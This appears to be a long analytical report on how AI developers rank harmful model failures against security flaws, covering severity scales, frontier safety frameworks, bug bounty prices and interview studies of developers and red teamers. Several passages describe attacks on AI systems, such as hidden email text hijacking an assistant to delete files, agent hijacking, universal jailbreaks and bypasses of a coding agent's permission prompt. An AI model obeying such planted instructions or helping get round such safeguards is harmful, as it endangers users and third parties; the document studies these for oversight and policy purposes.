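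For harmful content, Barlow instead proposes that each company write its own severity table, based on the worst outcomes for its product and audience. Hateful language in marketing for a children's book would rank higher than the same words on an internal page. This would at least give content failures a rating. However, Barlow lists financial exposure, regulatory exposure and brand damage alongside harm to customers, describes the harm of hateful output as "reputational to the brand", and says Intigriti's table for safety findings reflects what each one would have cost the client. The scale being replaced leaves out both business cost and harm to people. Barlow's table would mostly measure business cost, so it would rank the image error from the earlier example well above voice-clone fraud.

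### What counts as catastrophic

Developers of the most advanced models also publish *frontier safety frameworks*, rules for handling catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Twelve companies published them after a summit in Seoul in 2024. Unlike the security scales, these frameworks are based on harm to people, but most of them cover only very severe harm.

| Framework | Harm it is meant to prevent |
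|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident |
| xAI (2025) | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
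| Anthropic, version of April 2026 | "Catastrophic" harm in its plain meaning, with no number |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", which it doesn't define |

OpenAI's two figures differ because it wrote the second framework to meet legal requirements, including California's, while the first sets out its own approach to the most serious risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that the first framework covers a model's capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. It can therefore leave out a large danger that develops slowly or that nobody can measure yet.

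*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare all twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. For risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company will accept, the highest score was 28 per cent.

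No company published severity or probability scores for the scenarios it had developed, and none defined its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. A threshold of thousands of deaths is hard to apply without a probability. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what chance of such an event OpenAI would accept, and a one-in-ten chance requires different precautions from a one-in-a-million chance.

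Companies can write such ratings down. Cohere scored lowest overall, at 8 per cent, but had the clearest process for prioritising risks and rated the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high. NVIDIA's framework multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability", but doesn't apply the formula to specific scenarios. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is aspirational and that they assessed documents, so a company may do better or worse in private than on paper.

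Two companies have moved towards quantifying risk in 2026. In February, Anthropic rewrote its policy and added Risk Reports, which Anthropic (2026) says quantify risk across all its deployed models. In May, OpenAI said it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. The list leaves out harmful manipulation, and the framework doesn't give the estimates.

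The same rewrite made Anthropic's promises more conditional. The company had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

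### Frequent harms below the threshold

A threshold of 50 deaths in a single incident leaves out harms that occur one at a time. If a chatbot contributes to one suicide a week, the total of 52 deaths a year exceeds the threshold, but each death is a separate incident. Likewise, a fraud that takes $3,000 from each of a million people costs them $3 billion, yet no single theft comes near $1 billion. OpenAI gives its figures as examples of severe harm, so the definition could cover others. Its risk categories are more restrictive, because none of the four is about a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable user.

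Meta's framework comes closest to including a frequent harm. One of its catastrophic outcomes is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, which could include voice-cloning scams. But Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta commits to stop development only if the model would "uniquely enable" the threat. That condition isn't met if criminals could run the same fraud with a rival's product, regardless of how many people lose their savings.

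A high threshold makes sense because a framework that covered every harmful answer would bury its few dangerous findings, and because some catastrophes can't be put right afterwards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says catastrophic risks aren't the only ones the company considers important, and that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address others. Those are sensible places to deal with everyday harms, but a usage policy sets rules for how customers may use a model and doesn't help staff decide whether to fix encouragement of self-harm before a biased hiring tool.

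In 2025 OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk in its framework and kept only "high" and "critical", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Those levels applied to the framework's own risk categories, not to ordinary chatbot failures, for which OpenAI had no public ranking. OpenAI's internal incident plan may rank those failures, but outsiders can't tell whether it does so by harm, by cost or by a mixture of the two.

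### Can harmful content have a score?

Security teams can fairly answer much of this by saying that they built their scales for flaws that let attackers into computer systems. FIRST tells readers the same, so it makes little sense to fault CVSS for not measuring self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft also separate security from safety. Their red team classes stolen data and passwords as security impacts, and hate speech, violence and self-harm as safety impacts. It defines the safety categories with the company's Office of Responsible AI.

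They also consider the safety impacts hard to measure, partly because the same model can be low risk in one product and high risk in another. A model that helps with creative writing is much less dangerous than the same model summarising patients' records. A single severity score for making things up would be wrong for at least one of those products.

This explains why content failures don't belong in CVSS, but not why they have no scale of their own. A rating can take context into account. Microsoft already rates many leaks by how confidential the data is, which somebody has to decide case by case. Security scores also depend on judgement more than their decimal places suggest. If the order-lookup attacker has to log in as an ordinary customer first, the score drops from 7.5 to 6.5, and the flaw goes from high to medium. If the attacker needs no login but the scorer thinks the leaked details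 are a minor loss, the score is 5.3.

The history of CVSS shows how a harm scale could be made. A group of specialists sorted real vulnerabilities into low, medium, high and critical. They then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust a formula until it roughly reproduced those ratings, accepting errors of up to half a point, so the formula summarizes expert opinion. A developer could ask clinicians, fraud investigators and people who have been harmed to sort a few hundred past content failures in the same way. They would probably disagree more than security specialists do, particularly about political bias, but they would have less trouble rating encouragement of suicide as more severe than a swear word.

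### A ticket with two scores

One proposal is to record harm severity and commercial severity separately on every ticket. Security has some precedent for this. According to SecurityWeek, version 3.1 of CVSS allows sectors such as healthcare to add their own metrics while keeping the official score. The two tickets below and their figures are invented.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Chatbot encourages self-harm in long conversations | Order-lookup tool shows strangers' orders |
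| Who is hurt | Users | The shop's customers |
| People exposed per year | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of harm to each | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected number hurt | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harm to each | Serious injury or death | Lost privacy, some risk of fraud |
| **Harm severity** | **Critical** | **Medium** |
| **Commercial severity** | **Medium** (possible lawsuits) | **High** (fines, lost clients) |
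| CVSS 3.1 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Available remedies | Filter, one week; retraining, three months | Access check, one day |
| Decision | Start the filter tomorrow; retrain for the next version | Fix today |
| Reason for the order | The access check delays the filter by only one day | Quick and certain |
| Who decided, and next review | Named manager; 30 days | Named manager; after the fix |

The order leak still gets fixed first here because the repair is so quick. The scores don't determine the order of repairs, but people can use them later to check whether speed was really the reason, or whether failures with high commercial severity get fixed first even when their repairs are slow. For this check to work, different people should assign the two scores, because a manager who already knows that a failure costs the company little may be tempted to lower its harm score too.

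A company can measure two things on this ticket without pursuing two goals, so Jensen's warning about multiple goals doesn't count against it. Even a firm that cares only about profit needs to estimate the harm before it can estimate how much of that harm will lead to lawsuits or lost customers. At present a security ticket may have a precise score while a content ticket has none, so staff can justify almost any order, and the choice goes unrecorded.

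The legal risk of keeping candid records is a harder objection to answer. A company's lawyers may prefer that nobody fill in the harm score, and some staff would then write "medium" for everything. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring every developer to keep these records, or by giving some legal protection to companies that keep them honestly. That protection, however, would make it harder for victims to prove what the company knew.

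## Bug bounty prices: which flaws companies pay to hear about

Bug bounty rewards are a better sign of which flaws a company wants to hear about than its severity ratings, because the company has to pay each time someone earns a bounty, while assigning a rating costs it nothing. Outsiders can also compare rewards across developers. Rewards are still only a rough guide to severity, since a company may pay little for a report of a terrible flaw if the flaw is easy to find or many people have already reported it.

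Bounty programmes distinguish security flaws from *content issues*, which are failures in what a model says or shows that don't involve a breach of access or data.

| Programme | What earns a reward | Top reward | What earns nothing | Date of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Flaws in its products and infrastructure | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Jailbreaks and other model behaviour | November 2026 |
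| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | General jailbreaks | March 2026 |
| OpenAI, biology (private) | A jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biology questions | $50,000 | Other subjects | July 2026 |
| Google, AI products | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, data theft, phishing, model theft | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Jailbreaks and other content issues | October 2025 |
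| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws rated Moderate or higher | $30,000 | Content issues; prompt injection that affects only the attacker | April 2026 |
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | No maximum in the policy | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | May 2026 |
| Anthropic, model safety (private) | A jailbreak that works across many dangerous biology questions | $35,000 | Narrow jailbreaks; other subjects | 2026 |

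The largest and newest figure is OpenAI's top payout of $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI pays up to $30,000 for an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex (Schock, 2026, *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*).

Reporting the chatbot that encourages self-harm, which scored zero on CVSS, would also earn nothing under most of these programmes. At best, the finder might get a discretionary payment from OpenAI. All the security programmes are designed to pay for flaws like the order-lookup attack that exposes a stranger's data.

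### Google pays by flaw and by product

Google's highest reward is for reports of *rogue actions*, attacks that make an AI product change a victim's account or data. For example, hidden text in an email could make an assistant delete the user's files. The reward also depends on the product, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google pays up to $20,000 for a rogue action in a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 for one in a standard product, such as the coding agent Jules. Flaws that allow theft of sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in either tier and up to $10,000 in Google's remaining AI products. Flaws that allow phishing or model theft earn at most $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

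Paying more for flaws in flagship products makes sense whether Google ranks flaws by harm to people or by business cost. These products have more users, so a flaw can hurt more people, and they matter more to Google's business. The price tiers would distinguish the two motives only if a minor product put its users in unusual danger and Google still paid the lower rate.

Google pays a quarter as much for a report of model theft as for a report of a hijacked user account, although a stolen model is mostly Google's loss. On this price list, at least, harm to users ranks above harm to the company, though Google may expect to hear about the worst model thefts through its other security programmes. Microsoft's severity scale, by contrast, rates theft of a confidential model above the reconstruction of users' private inputs.

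Before October 2025, Google came closer still to paying for expected harm. In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which then covered AI products, it set rewards by impact and probability. Impact included privacy violations, financial loss, other harm to users and the number of users at risk, so the grid was a rough version of the formula for harm severity:

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
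|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium probability | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low probability | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

However, Google left jailbreaks and false answers off the grid. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024), Google staff members Brown and Jaycox give three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it's hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so fixing them all may be impossible.

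The second and third reasons are strong arguments against paying per report. If Google paid $500 for every new wording that made Gemini say something harmful, and 100,000 people each found one, it would owe $50 million and might have learned about only a handful of underlying weaknesses.

The first reason is weaker. It fits a researcher who gets a chatbot to swear, since nobody is hurt. But a chatbot that encourages someone to stop taking their medication harms them in their own session too. The reason also doesn't account for third parties, because a fraudster can write a scam in a private session and then send it to thousands of people.

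Google says it handles content issues outside its bug bounty. In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) direct people to the feedback buttons inside each product. These record the context and the model version, which Google's AI safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a sensible route for users who notice a bad answer, but it doesn't help someone whose voice has been cloned, because that person has no answer to report.

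Google also struggled to reproduce reports, even good ones with a clear video of the bad behaviour. When an attempt fails, Brown and Jaycox explain, staff can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the failure happens only about once in a hundred tries.

In its first year of paying for reports of flaws in generative AI, Google received more than 140. About one in six led a product team to act, which Brown and Jaycox say is similar to the rate across Google's bounties generally. The payments came to just over $50,000. By October 2025 the total for AI products had passed $430,000, still small compared with the $17 million Google paid across all its programmes in 2025.

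### OpenAI's safety bounty

OpenAI has gone further than Google in paying for flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities. Its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, has three main categories.

OpenAI pays for reports of attacks in which planted text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. It also pays for reports of its agents performing forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or doing something else that could plausibly cause material harm.

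**Proprietary information.** This covers model outputs that reveal OpenAI's secrets about reasoning, as well as flaws that expose other company secrets.

**Account and platform integrity.** Someone might get round the controls on automated use, for example, or evade a ban.

A company secret therefore counts as a safety matter, which is odd if safety means protecting people from harm. One argument for keeping a model's reasoning private is that it may contain dangerous details that the final answer leaves out. But OpenAI lists these leaks under "Proprietary Information", and OpenAI is the obvious beneficiary of the secrecy. These leaks are the same kind of failure as the one in the earlier invented example. Account integrity is a mixed case, because evading a ban may cost OpenAI money but may also let a scammer back in.

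Requiring a hijack to work half the time makes reports easier to check, but it measures harm poorly. An attack that works one time in ten fails the test, yet a criminal who tried it on 100,000 people's agents would hijack about 10,000 of them. The essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises the threshold as far too high, but also quotes a programme rule under which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke.

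OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks, giving rude language and easily searchable information as examples. It may pay for other flaws case by case if they create "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition rules out more failures than the first. The self-harm chatbot clearly creates a direct path to user harm, but the remedy may be months of retraining, which nobody outside the company can write up as a discrete step. This rule also mentions only users, so there is a weaker case for paying for reports about harm to third parties.

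The company has been consistent about its reasons. When it opened its first bounty in 2023, it said that model safety issues didn't fit well in such a programme because investigating them took extensive specialist research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. It calls disallowed content "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes" in the rules for its 2026 safety programme. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes another rule, that the programme rewards bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements".

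These reasons concern how easily OpenAI can buy and use a report, so the excluded failures may still be serious. Harms with no quick technical fix probably get less outside attention as a result, because researchers who need the money will look for something else.

OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for a safety flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Its security programme paid up to $100,000 at the time, over 13 times as much. Average payments were much closer, though the safety programme had made too few for a reliable comparison. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found that a few days after the launch it had rewarded two flaws at an average of $500, while the security programme had averaged $590.95 over the previous three months. A later essay counted six safety rewards in total and a recent average of $250, the minimum.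 It gives as the most likely explanation that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but also suggests that too few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI is defining eligible flaws narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or rejected, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

### The content failures that do earn money

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay large rewards for a *universal jailbreak*, which works across many questions instead of unlocking a single answer. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on dangerous biology from $25,000 to $50,000. The new reward is more than the $30,000 it pays for an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT, and almost seven times the most it pays for a hijacked agent under its safety programme.

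The design avoids most of the objections to paying for content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which preceded the current programme, required the finder to use one prompt, starting from a clean chat, to get answers to all five questions without triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed would get the full $25,000. Staff could therefore check each entry against a fixed test, did not have to decide whether two jailbreaks were duplicates, and knew the maximum payout for a full success.

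Anthropic instead pays on a sliding scale. Participants accepted into its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* receive a set of harmful biology questions, and the company grades the answers for detail and accuracy. The top reward rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and is now $35,000. Both companies choose who may take part and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. This limits the spread of dangerous methods, but the public may never learn what participants found or how long a repair took.

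So companies can pay for reports of content failures. They have chosen failures that could contribute to mass deaths, which fits the focus of their frontier safety frameworks. A developer could use the same method for a more ordinary harm. For example, it could write fifty conversations with a suicidal user, have clinicians define a dangerous answer, and pay the first person to find a general way of producing one. None of the programmes in the table does this.

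It's harder to say whether the high price reflects concern for people or for the business, because a pandemic traced to a chatbot would be ruinous for both. Government action can also turn a harm to outsiders into a commercial problem. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the episode showed that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, and the company announced a programme for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. But Anthropic's biology bounties predate this episode, so government pressure can't be the whole explanation.

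Anthropic also drafted a severity scale for these cyber jailbreaks, which is some evidence that a company can score harmful content. It adds up scores for four things: how much a jailbreak gives attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The total determines which of five levels the jailbreak gets, from informational to critical, which staff may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero. For example, one that got a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been severe in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

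This scale measures added danger but doesn't directly estimate how many people would be hurt. It is also narrow, because the safeguards behind it are for cybersecurity. Anthropic places ordinary fraud and scams outside their scope, so voice-clone fraud would need another scale. Anthropic says separate safeguards block some of the excluded activities.

### What else goes into a price

Microsoft publishes both severity ratings and rewards for flaws, and the rewards follow severity only loosely. The flaws below are all rated Critical in its *Copilot Bounty Program*.

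| Critical flaw | High-quality report | Low-quality report |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| Manipulation of a model's answers | $8,000 | $2,000 |

Microsoft can pay almost four times as much for one flaw as for another it considers equally severe. It pays a third as much for a badly written report of code injection as for a good report of the same flaw, so part of the payment is evidently for saving its staff work. A high-quality report of a code injection flaw rated Important, one level below Critical, earns $20,000, which is more than Microsoft pays for any report of a critical flaw that manipulates the model's answers.

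Prices also depend on how hard flaws are to find. In 2026 Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and cut payments for its Chrome browser. Paganini (2026), in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, connects the changes to AI tools that automate much of the search for flaws. A Chrome flaw can presumably do as much damage as it could the year before, but Google no longer has to pay as much to hear about one. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) says Google expects its total payments to keep rising, so the changes weren't simply a way to save money. Companies also have to read the reports they receive, and the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared programme for widely used software, paused submissions as AI-generated reports arrived in large numbers.

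A rough formula shows how these considerations fit together. The most a company should rationally pay for a report is

chance it would otherwise learn too late × chance a fix works × loss the fix would avert

minus the cost of handling the report and its share of the useless ones. If the company cares only about business cost, "loss" means commercial severity. If it cares about people, harm severity counts too. But the first two terms can make the price low in either case. Thousands of users may already have complained about a harmful answer, and there may be no reliable fix. The company also has no reason to pay its maximum if someone will look for the flaw for $500.

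Security researchers have another advantage on price because criminals and spy agencies will buy some of the flaws they find, so a company that wants the report has to compete with those buyers. Hardly anyone besides the company would pay for proof that its chatbot gives bad advice to people with eating disorders, except perhaps a lawyer suing the company.

For these reasons, a zero in the table is weak evidence that a company ranks a harm last, though it is much better evidence that outsiders have no financial reason to look for it. This may not matter if the company's own tests are good. But if those tests miss a failure that harms people who don't use the product, complaints and bounties are unlikely to reveal it.

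### Two attempts to pay for harm

In 2021, Twitter held a contest to find harms in the image-cropping tool that Galinkin later discussed. It gave contestants the code and asked them to show whom the tool could hurt. Judges considered the type of harm, how damaging it was, its likelihood and the number of people affected, so the contest came much closer than an ordinary bounty to ranking flaws by the severity of their harm.

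The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces, altered them step by step, and found that the tool tended to favour faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other prize-winners found that it could crop out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs, and that it favoured English text over Arabic. The top prize was $3,500. The prizes totalled $7,000, which is less than Google now offers for one rogue action in a flagship product.

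The prizes were fixed in advance, so Twitter didn't have to worry about paying for thousands of similar reports. Twitter had also already begun showing most photos uncropped, so acting on the findings would cost it little. The contest is therefore good evidence that outsiders can find and rank social harms cheaply, but it doesn't show whether a company would pay to learn about a harm in a product it depends on. Twitter laid off most of the team behind the contest in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

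The second attempt dealt with unreliable failures. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024). Participants had to submit evaluations showing a pattern in the model's behaviour, not just a single bad answer. A panel from OLMo's safety programme paid those who showed that the institute needed to tell the public more about what the model was for, what it could do or what hazards it posed.

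The panel paid for corrections to the documentation, which made the reports far easier to act on than ones that call for retraining. The reward also depended on whether the published description was adequate, so a report of a severe harm that the institute had already disclosed could earn less than a report of a mild one it had overlooked. The exercise suggests that a bounty can handle probabilistic failures if its rules call for statistics, but it doesn't show whether anyone will then repair the model.

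Brown and Jaycox said Google also planned to give grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks and find objective ways to classify their impact. Grants pay for the work whether or not it turns up a flaw, so they suit harms that take months to investigate.

### Reports that companies declined to fix

Even security researchers sometimes report a problem that the company doesn't consider a flaw. In September 2025 the security firm FireTail told Google that Gemini would follow instructions hidden from the user in text. Google replied that this wasn't a security bug and that attackers could exploit it only through *social engineering*, or tricking a person into helping. The technology news site BleepingComputer reported the exchange.

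It also reported a dispute at Microsoft in January 2026. John Russell, a security engineer, had described four problems with Copilot, including prompt injection. Microsoft closed the reports, saying they fell outside its published criteria. It gave general reasons for such decisions, including that an attack crosses no security boundary or affects only the person making the request.

Neither reason has much to do with how badly people could be hurt. A lot of fraud is social engineering, and its victims lose money. Still, Google and Microsoft may have been right that these problems were minor, and fixing everything researchers report would leave a company less time for worse failures. These arguments were enough to close the reports, but that doesn't mean commercial cost decided the outcome.

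Companies sometimes rule out a whole class of reports in advance. Anthropic says in its security policy that users are responsible if they let Claude Code, its coding agent, edit files without asking and other software then runs those files. It also doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, because it publishes those prompts itself. That decision is easy to defend, since a leaked prompt does little harm to Anthropic or anyone else. The rule about file edits is more debatable, because users chose the setting but may not have understood the danger.

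The same Anthropic policy contains a rare public example of deferral. Anthropic says it is working on a broader fix for flaws that let commands bypass Claude Code's permission prompt, and that it will probably close new reports of them as duplicates. Microsoft likewise usually pays nothing for types of flaw if it is already investigating broad fixes for them. A researcher who reports one of these flaws may get no money and see no immediate fix.

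## Interviews with the developers and testers who do the ranking

Staff may not closely follow their company's written severity scales and bounty prices, so researchers have asked the people who build and test AI products how they decide which risks matter. The most direct evidence comes from *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. All of them built AI agents for users, most often for customer support, IT or corporate services.

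### What IBM developers put first

Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles that worried them most for their product, from a list of eight that included privacy, fairness and reliability. They then marked the relevant risks under those principles. The researchers drew five of these risks at random, and the developer ranked them by importance and explained the order.

| | Reason | Developers (of 35) |
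|---|---|---|
| Moved a risk up | The agent would do its task badly | 14 |
| | Users would lose trust or stop using it | 13 |
| | The agent would fail once it was live | 12 |
| | The company would break regulations | 11 |
| | Clients or current business goals made it urgent | 9 |
| Held repairs back | Engineering cost | 22 |
| | Unclear ownership of the risk | 15 |
| | Worse performance from the agent | 12 |
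| | Competing business priorities | 10 |
| | Time pressure | 9 |

The numbers show how many developers raised each reason, not how much weight they gave it, so the gap between 14 and 9 means little. But every reason for moving a risk up the ranking concerns the product, its customers or the law.

Lee and colleagues conclude that developers considered product and business risks before wider harms such as job loss and loss of privacy. By contrast, in a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, jobs and privacy were among the public's main worries about AI. Lee and colleagues think the reason was how the teams looked for risks, rather than ignorance of these harms. In their view, the teams asked whether the product would work, sell and launch, and those questions seldom lead teams to consider job loss.

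The paper lists each developer's ranking, and these are more mixed. Sixteen developers included a leak of personal or confidential information among their five risks, and 13 of them appear to have ranked one first. But this category covers both personal details and company secrets, so a developer could rank it first because of either. One did so because clients always worry about personal information reaching outside tools, while another was thinking of proprietary data.

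There is little evidence on job loss. Only one developer had it among the five, and ranked it fourth. It could come up only for the three people who had chosen human, social and environmental wellbeing as a principle, so the others never ranked it against anything. There is also a case for leaving job loss out of triage, because an agent that does a clerk's work is doing what the customer bought it for, and an engineer can't fix that with a patch.

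Discrimination is a fairer test, because an ordinary fault can cause a product to discriminate. Two developers had discrimination among the five failures they ranked, and both put it last. Their rankings fit the conclusion, but two people are too few to establish it.

The study is also limited because the developers ranked risks in an exercise rather than ranking real tickets, and because it relied on their own accounts of their behaviour. All had already worked on the risks of agents, so they were probably more alert to those risks than most developers. The three people who coded the interviews worked for IBM at the time, although colleagues from outside the company helped develop the themes.

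One company does not represent the whole industry, but the general pattern is common. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other development. Most of the studies concern older, predictive systems, though, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may be different.

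### Risks that nobody knows how to fix

IBM found that developers tended to rank a risk higher if they didn't know how to fix it, and lower if the fix looked easy. One developer ranked leaks of proprietary data near the top because an agent can leak data in unpredictable ways and "the way to mitigate that is not fully understood yet".

This seems to contradict the earlier rule for ordering repairs, which favours quick and certain fixes. The likely reason is that participants ranked problems by importance, and people stop worrying about an easy problem once someone knows the solution. Lee and colleagues didn't track the repairs, so their rankings reflect severity more than priority.

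Developers' reasons for holding back on safeguards reveal more about their priorities. They usually made an agent safer by making it do less, such as by requiring it to ask permission before deleting anything, giving it fewer tools, or having it follow a fixed sequence of steps instead of planning its own. Each restriction removed some of what customers were paying for. Many of the checks also relied on AI models, and 17 developers worried that the checks would be as inconsistent as the agents.

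Unclear ownership can stall a repair even when everyone agrees that the risk is serious. One engineer, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, promised to make its behaviour as reproducible as possible but said anything beyond that was the organisation's responsibility. Another developer's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw. The team that owned the tool had other priorities, so the developer's team had to work around the flaw.

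### When a finding threatens the launch

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) describe what can happen when testers report a real problem that is expensive to fix, drawing on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked close to it. Eleven described testing that started only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding could mean rebuilding part of it.

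One tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise, the boss was hinting that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another was on a team that made weather prediction software report disasters that hadn't happened, and found they could pause the sensors connected to it. Managers first thought the invented disasters might make good publicity on social media. Later, after the testers had found a way into the system that the defence team couldn't close, the managers were furious and ordered them to stop.

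False disaster warnings could endanger people who have never heard of the software, so this may have been a severe failure by any measure of harm. But the account comes only from the testers. Their managers might have said that the attacks were unrealistic or that they planned to deal with the flaw later. Both testers worked for outside firms, which may have had less influence than an internal team.

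At IBM, participants ranked a risk higher on a whiteboard when they didn't know how to fix it. In the weather case, the test seems to have ended partly because of a flaw that nobody could fix. A developer loses nothing by calling a difficult problem important in an interview, but a manager with a launch date who does the same may have to delay the product. If this explains the difference, exercises like IBM's overstate how much attention difficult risks get in practice. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from two small studies in different countries.

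### Whom the tests protect

Testers also influence the ranking earlier, when they choose what to look for. Ren and colleagues found that red teams rarely used research on the product's users. One tester tried to imagine the user's point of view, and one company recruited aggressive users to act as attackers. When asked whom they were protecting, the testers gave vague and varied answers, including gullible people, teenagers, and "only consumers" of an online shop.

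*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap among 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts. The question of "risk for whom" often went unaddressed. Most of them assessed harm to a generic population, without asking whether an answer might be worse for a child or an elderly person.

The choice of prompts affects the ranking, because a team is unlikely to rank a failure that it never tests for. One researcher chose mostly prompts about illegal activity and considered fake news about celebrities less severe. That may be right, but it was one person's judgement about harm to a third party, the celebrity. Ten of the 22 reused existing collections of prompts and usually adopted their definitions of harm. Nineteen tested only single questions and answers, which would miss a chatbot that encourages self-harm only after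 a long conversation.

Fifteen of the 22 participants were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the study shows how researchers make safety tests, not how companies rank failures. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also focused mainly on differences between users. The testers' questions had even less to do with harm to people who never use the product.

Studies of company red teams are scarce because outsiders have little opportunity to study the teams and companies have little incentive to disclose what the teams do, as Microsoft researchers Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues point out in their essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024). Outsiders therefore lack a clear picture of which harms the teams neglect.

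### How a harm gets a place in the queue

The interviews suggest how harmful failures could be ranked last without anyone choosing profit over people. Before developers learn of a risk, they already want the agent to be accurate, users to adopt it, and the launch to be on time. They rank the risk by how much it threatens those goals. Harm to a user often threatens several of them, while harm to a third party may threaten none.

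All five of the IBM developers' reasons apply when a shop's chatbot reveals a stranger's order: the chatbot has done its task badly, customers lose trust, the failure is live, the shop may have broken privacy law, and the shop will complain. In the voice-clone fraud, the clone sounds right, the fraudster is a satisfied user, the service keeps running and no client complains, so regulation is the only reason that could apply, and only if a rule covers the case.

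Low pass-through of the company's costs to its developers would produce the same ranking, but the remedy might be different. Even if a court made the company pay for the fraud in full, the money might come out of the legal department's budget, while the developers' targets were still accuracy and the launch date. Higher penalties would then change the ranking only if a manager made avoiding them a goal for the team that does the repairs.

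Deng and colleagues describe several cases that fit this account. Work on explaining how models reach their answers gained support once customers asked for it. Some companies included good documentation of model evaluations in staff performance targets, and staff kept it up even though it was laborious. In an earlier study, companies had sometimes told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias, a goal under which a biased answer matters once a journalist finds it.

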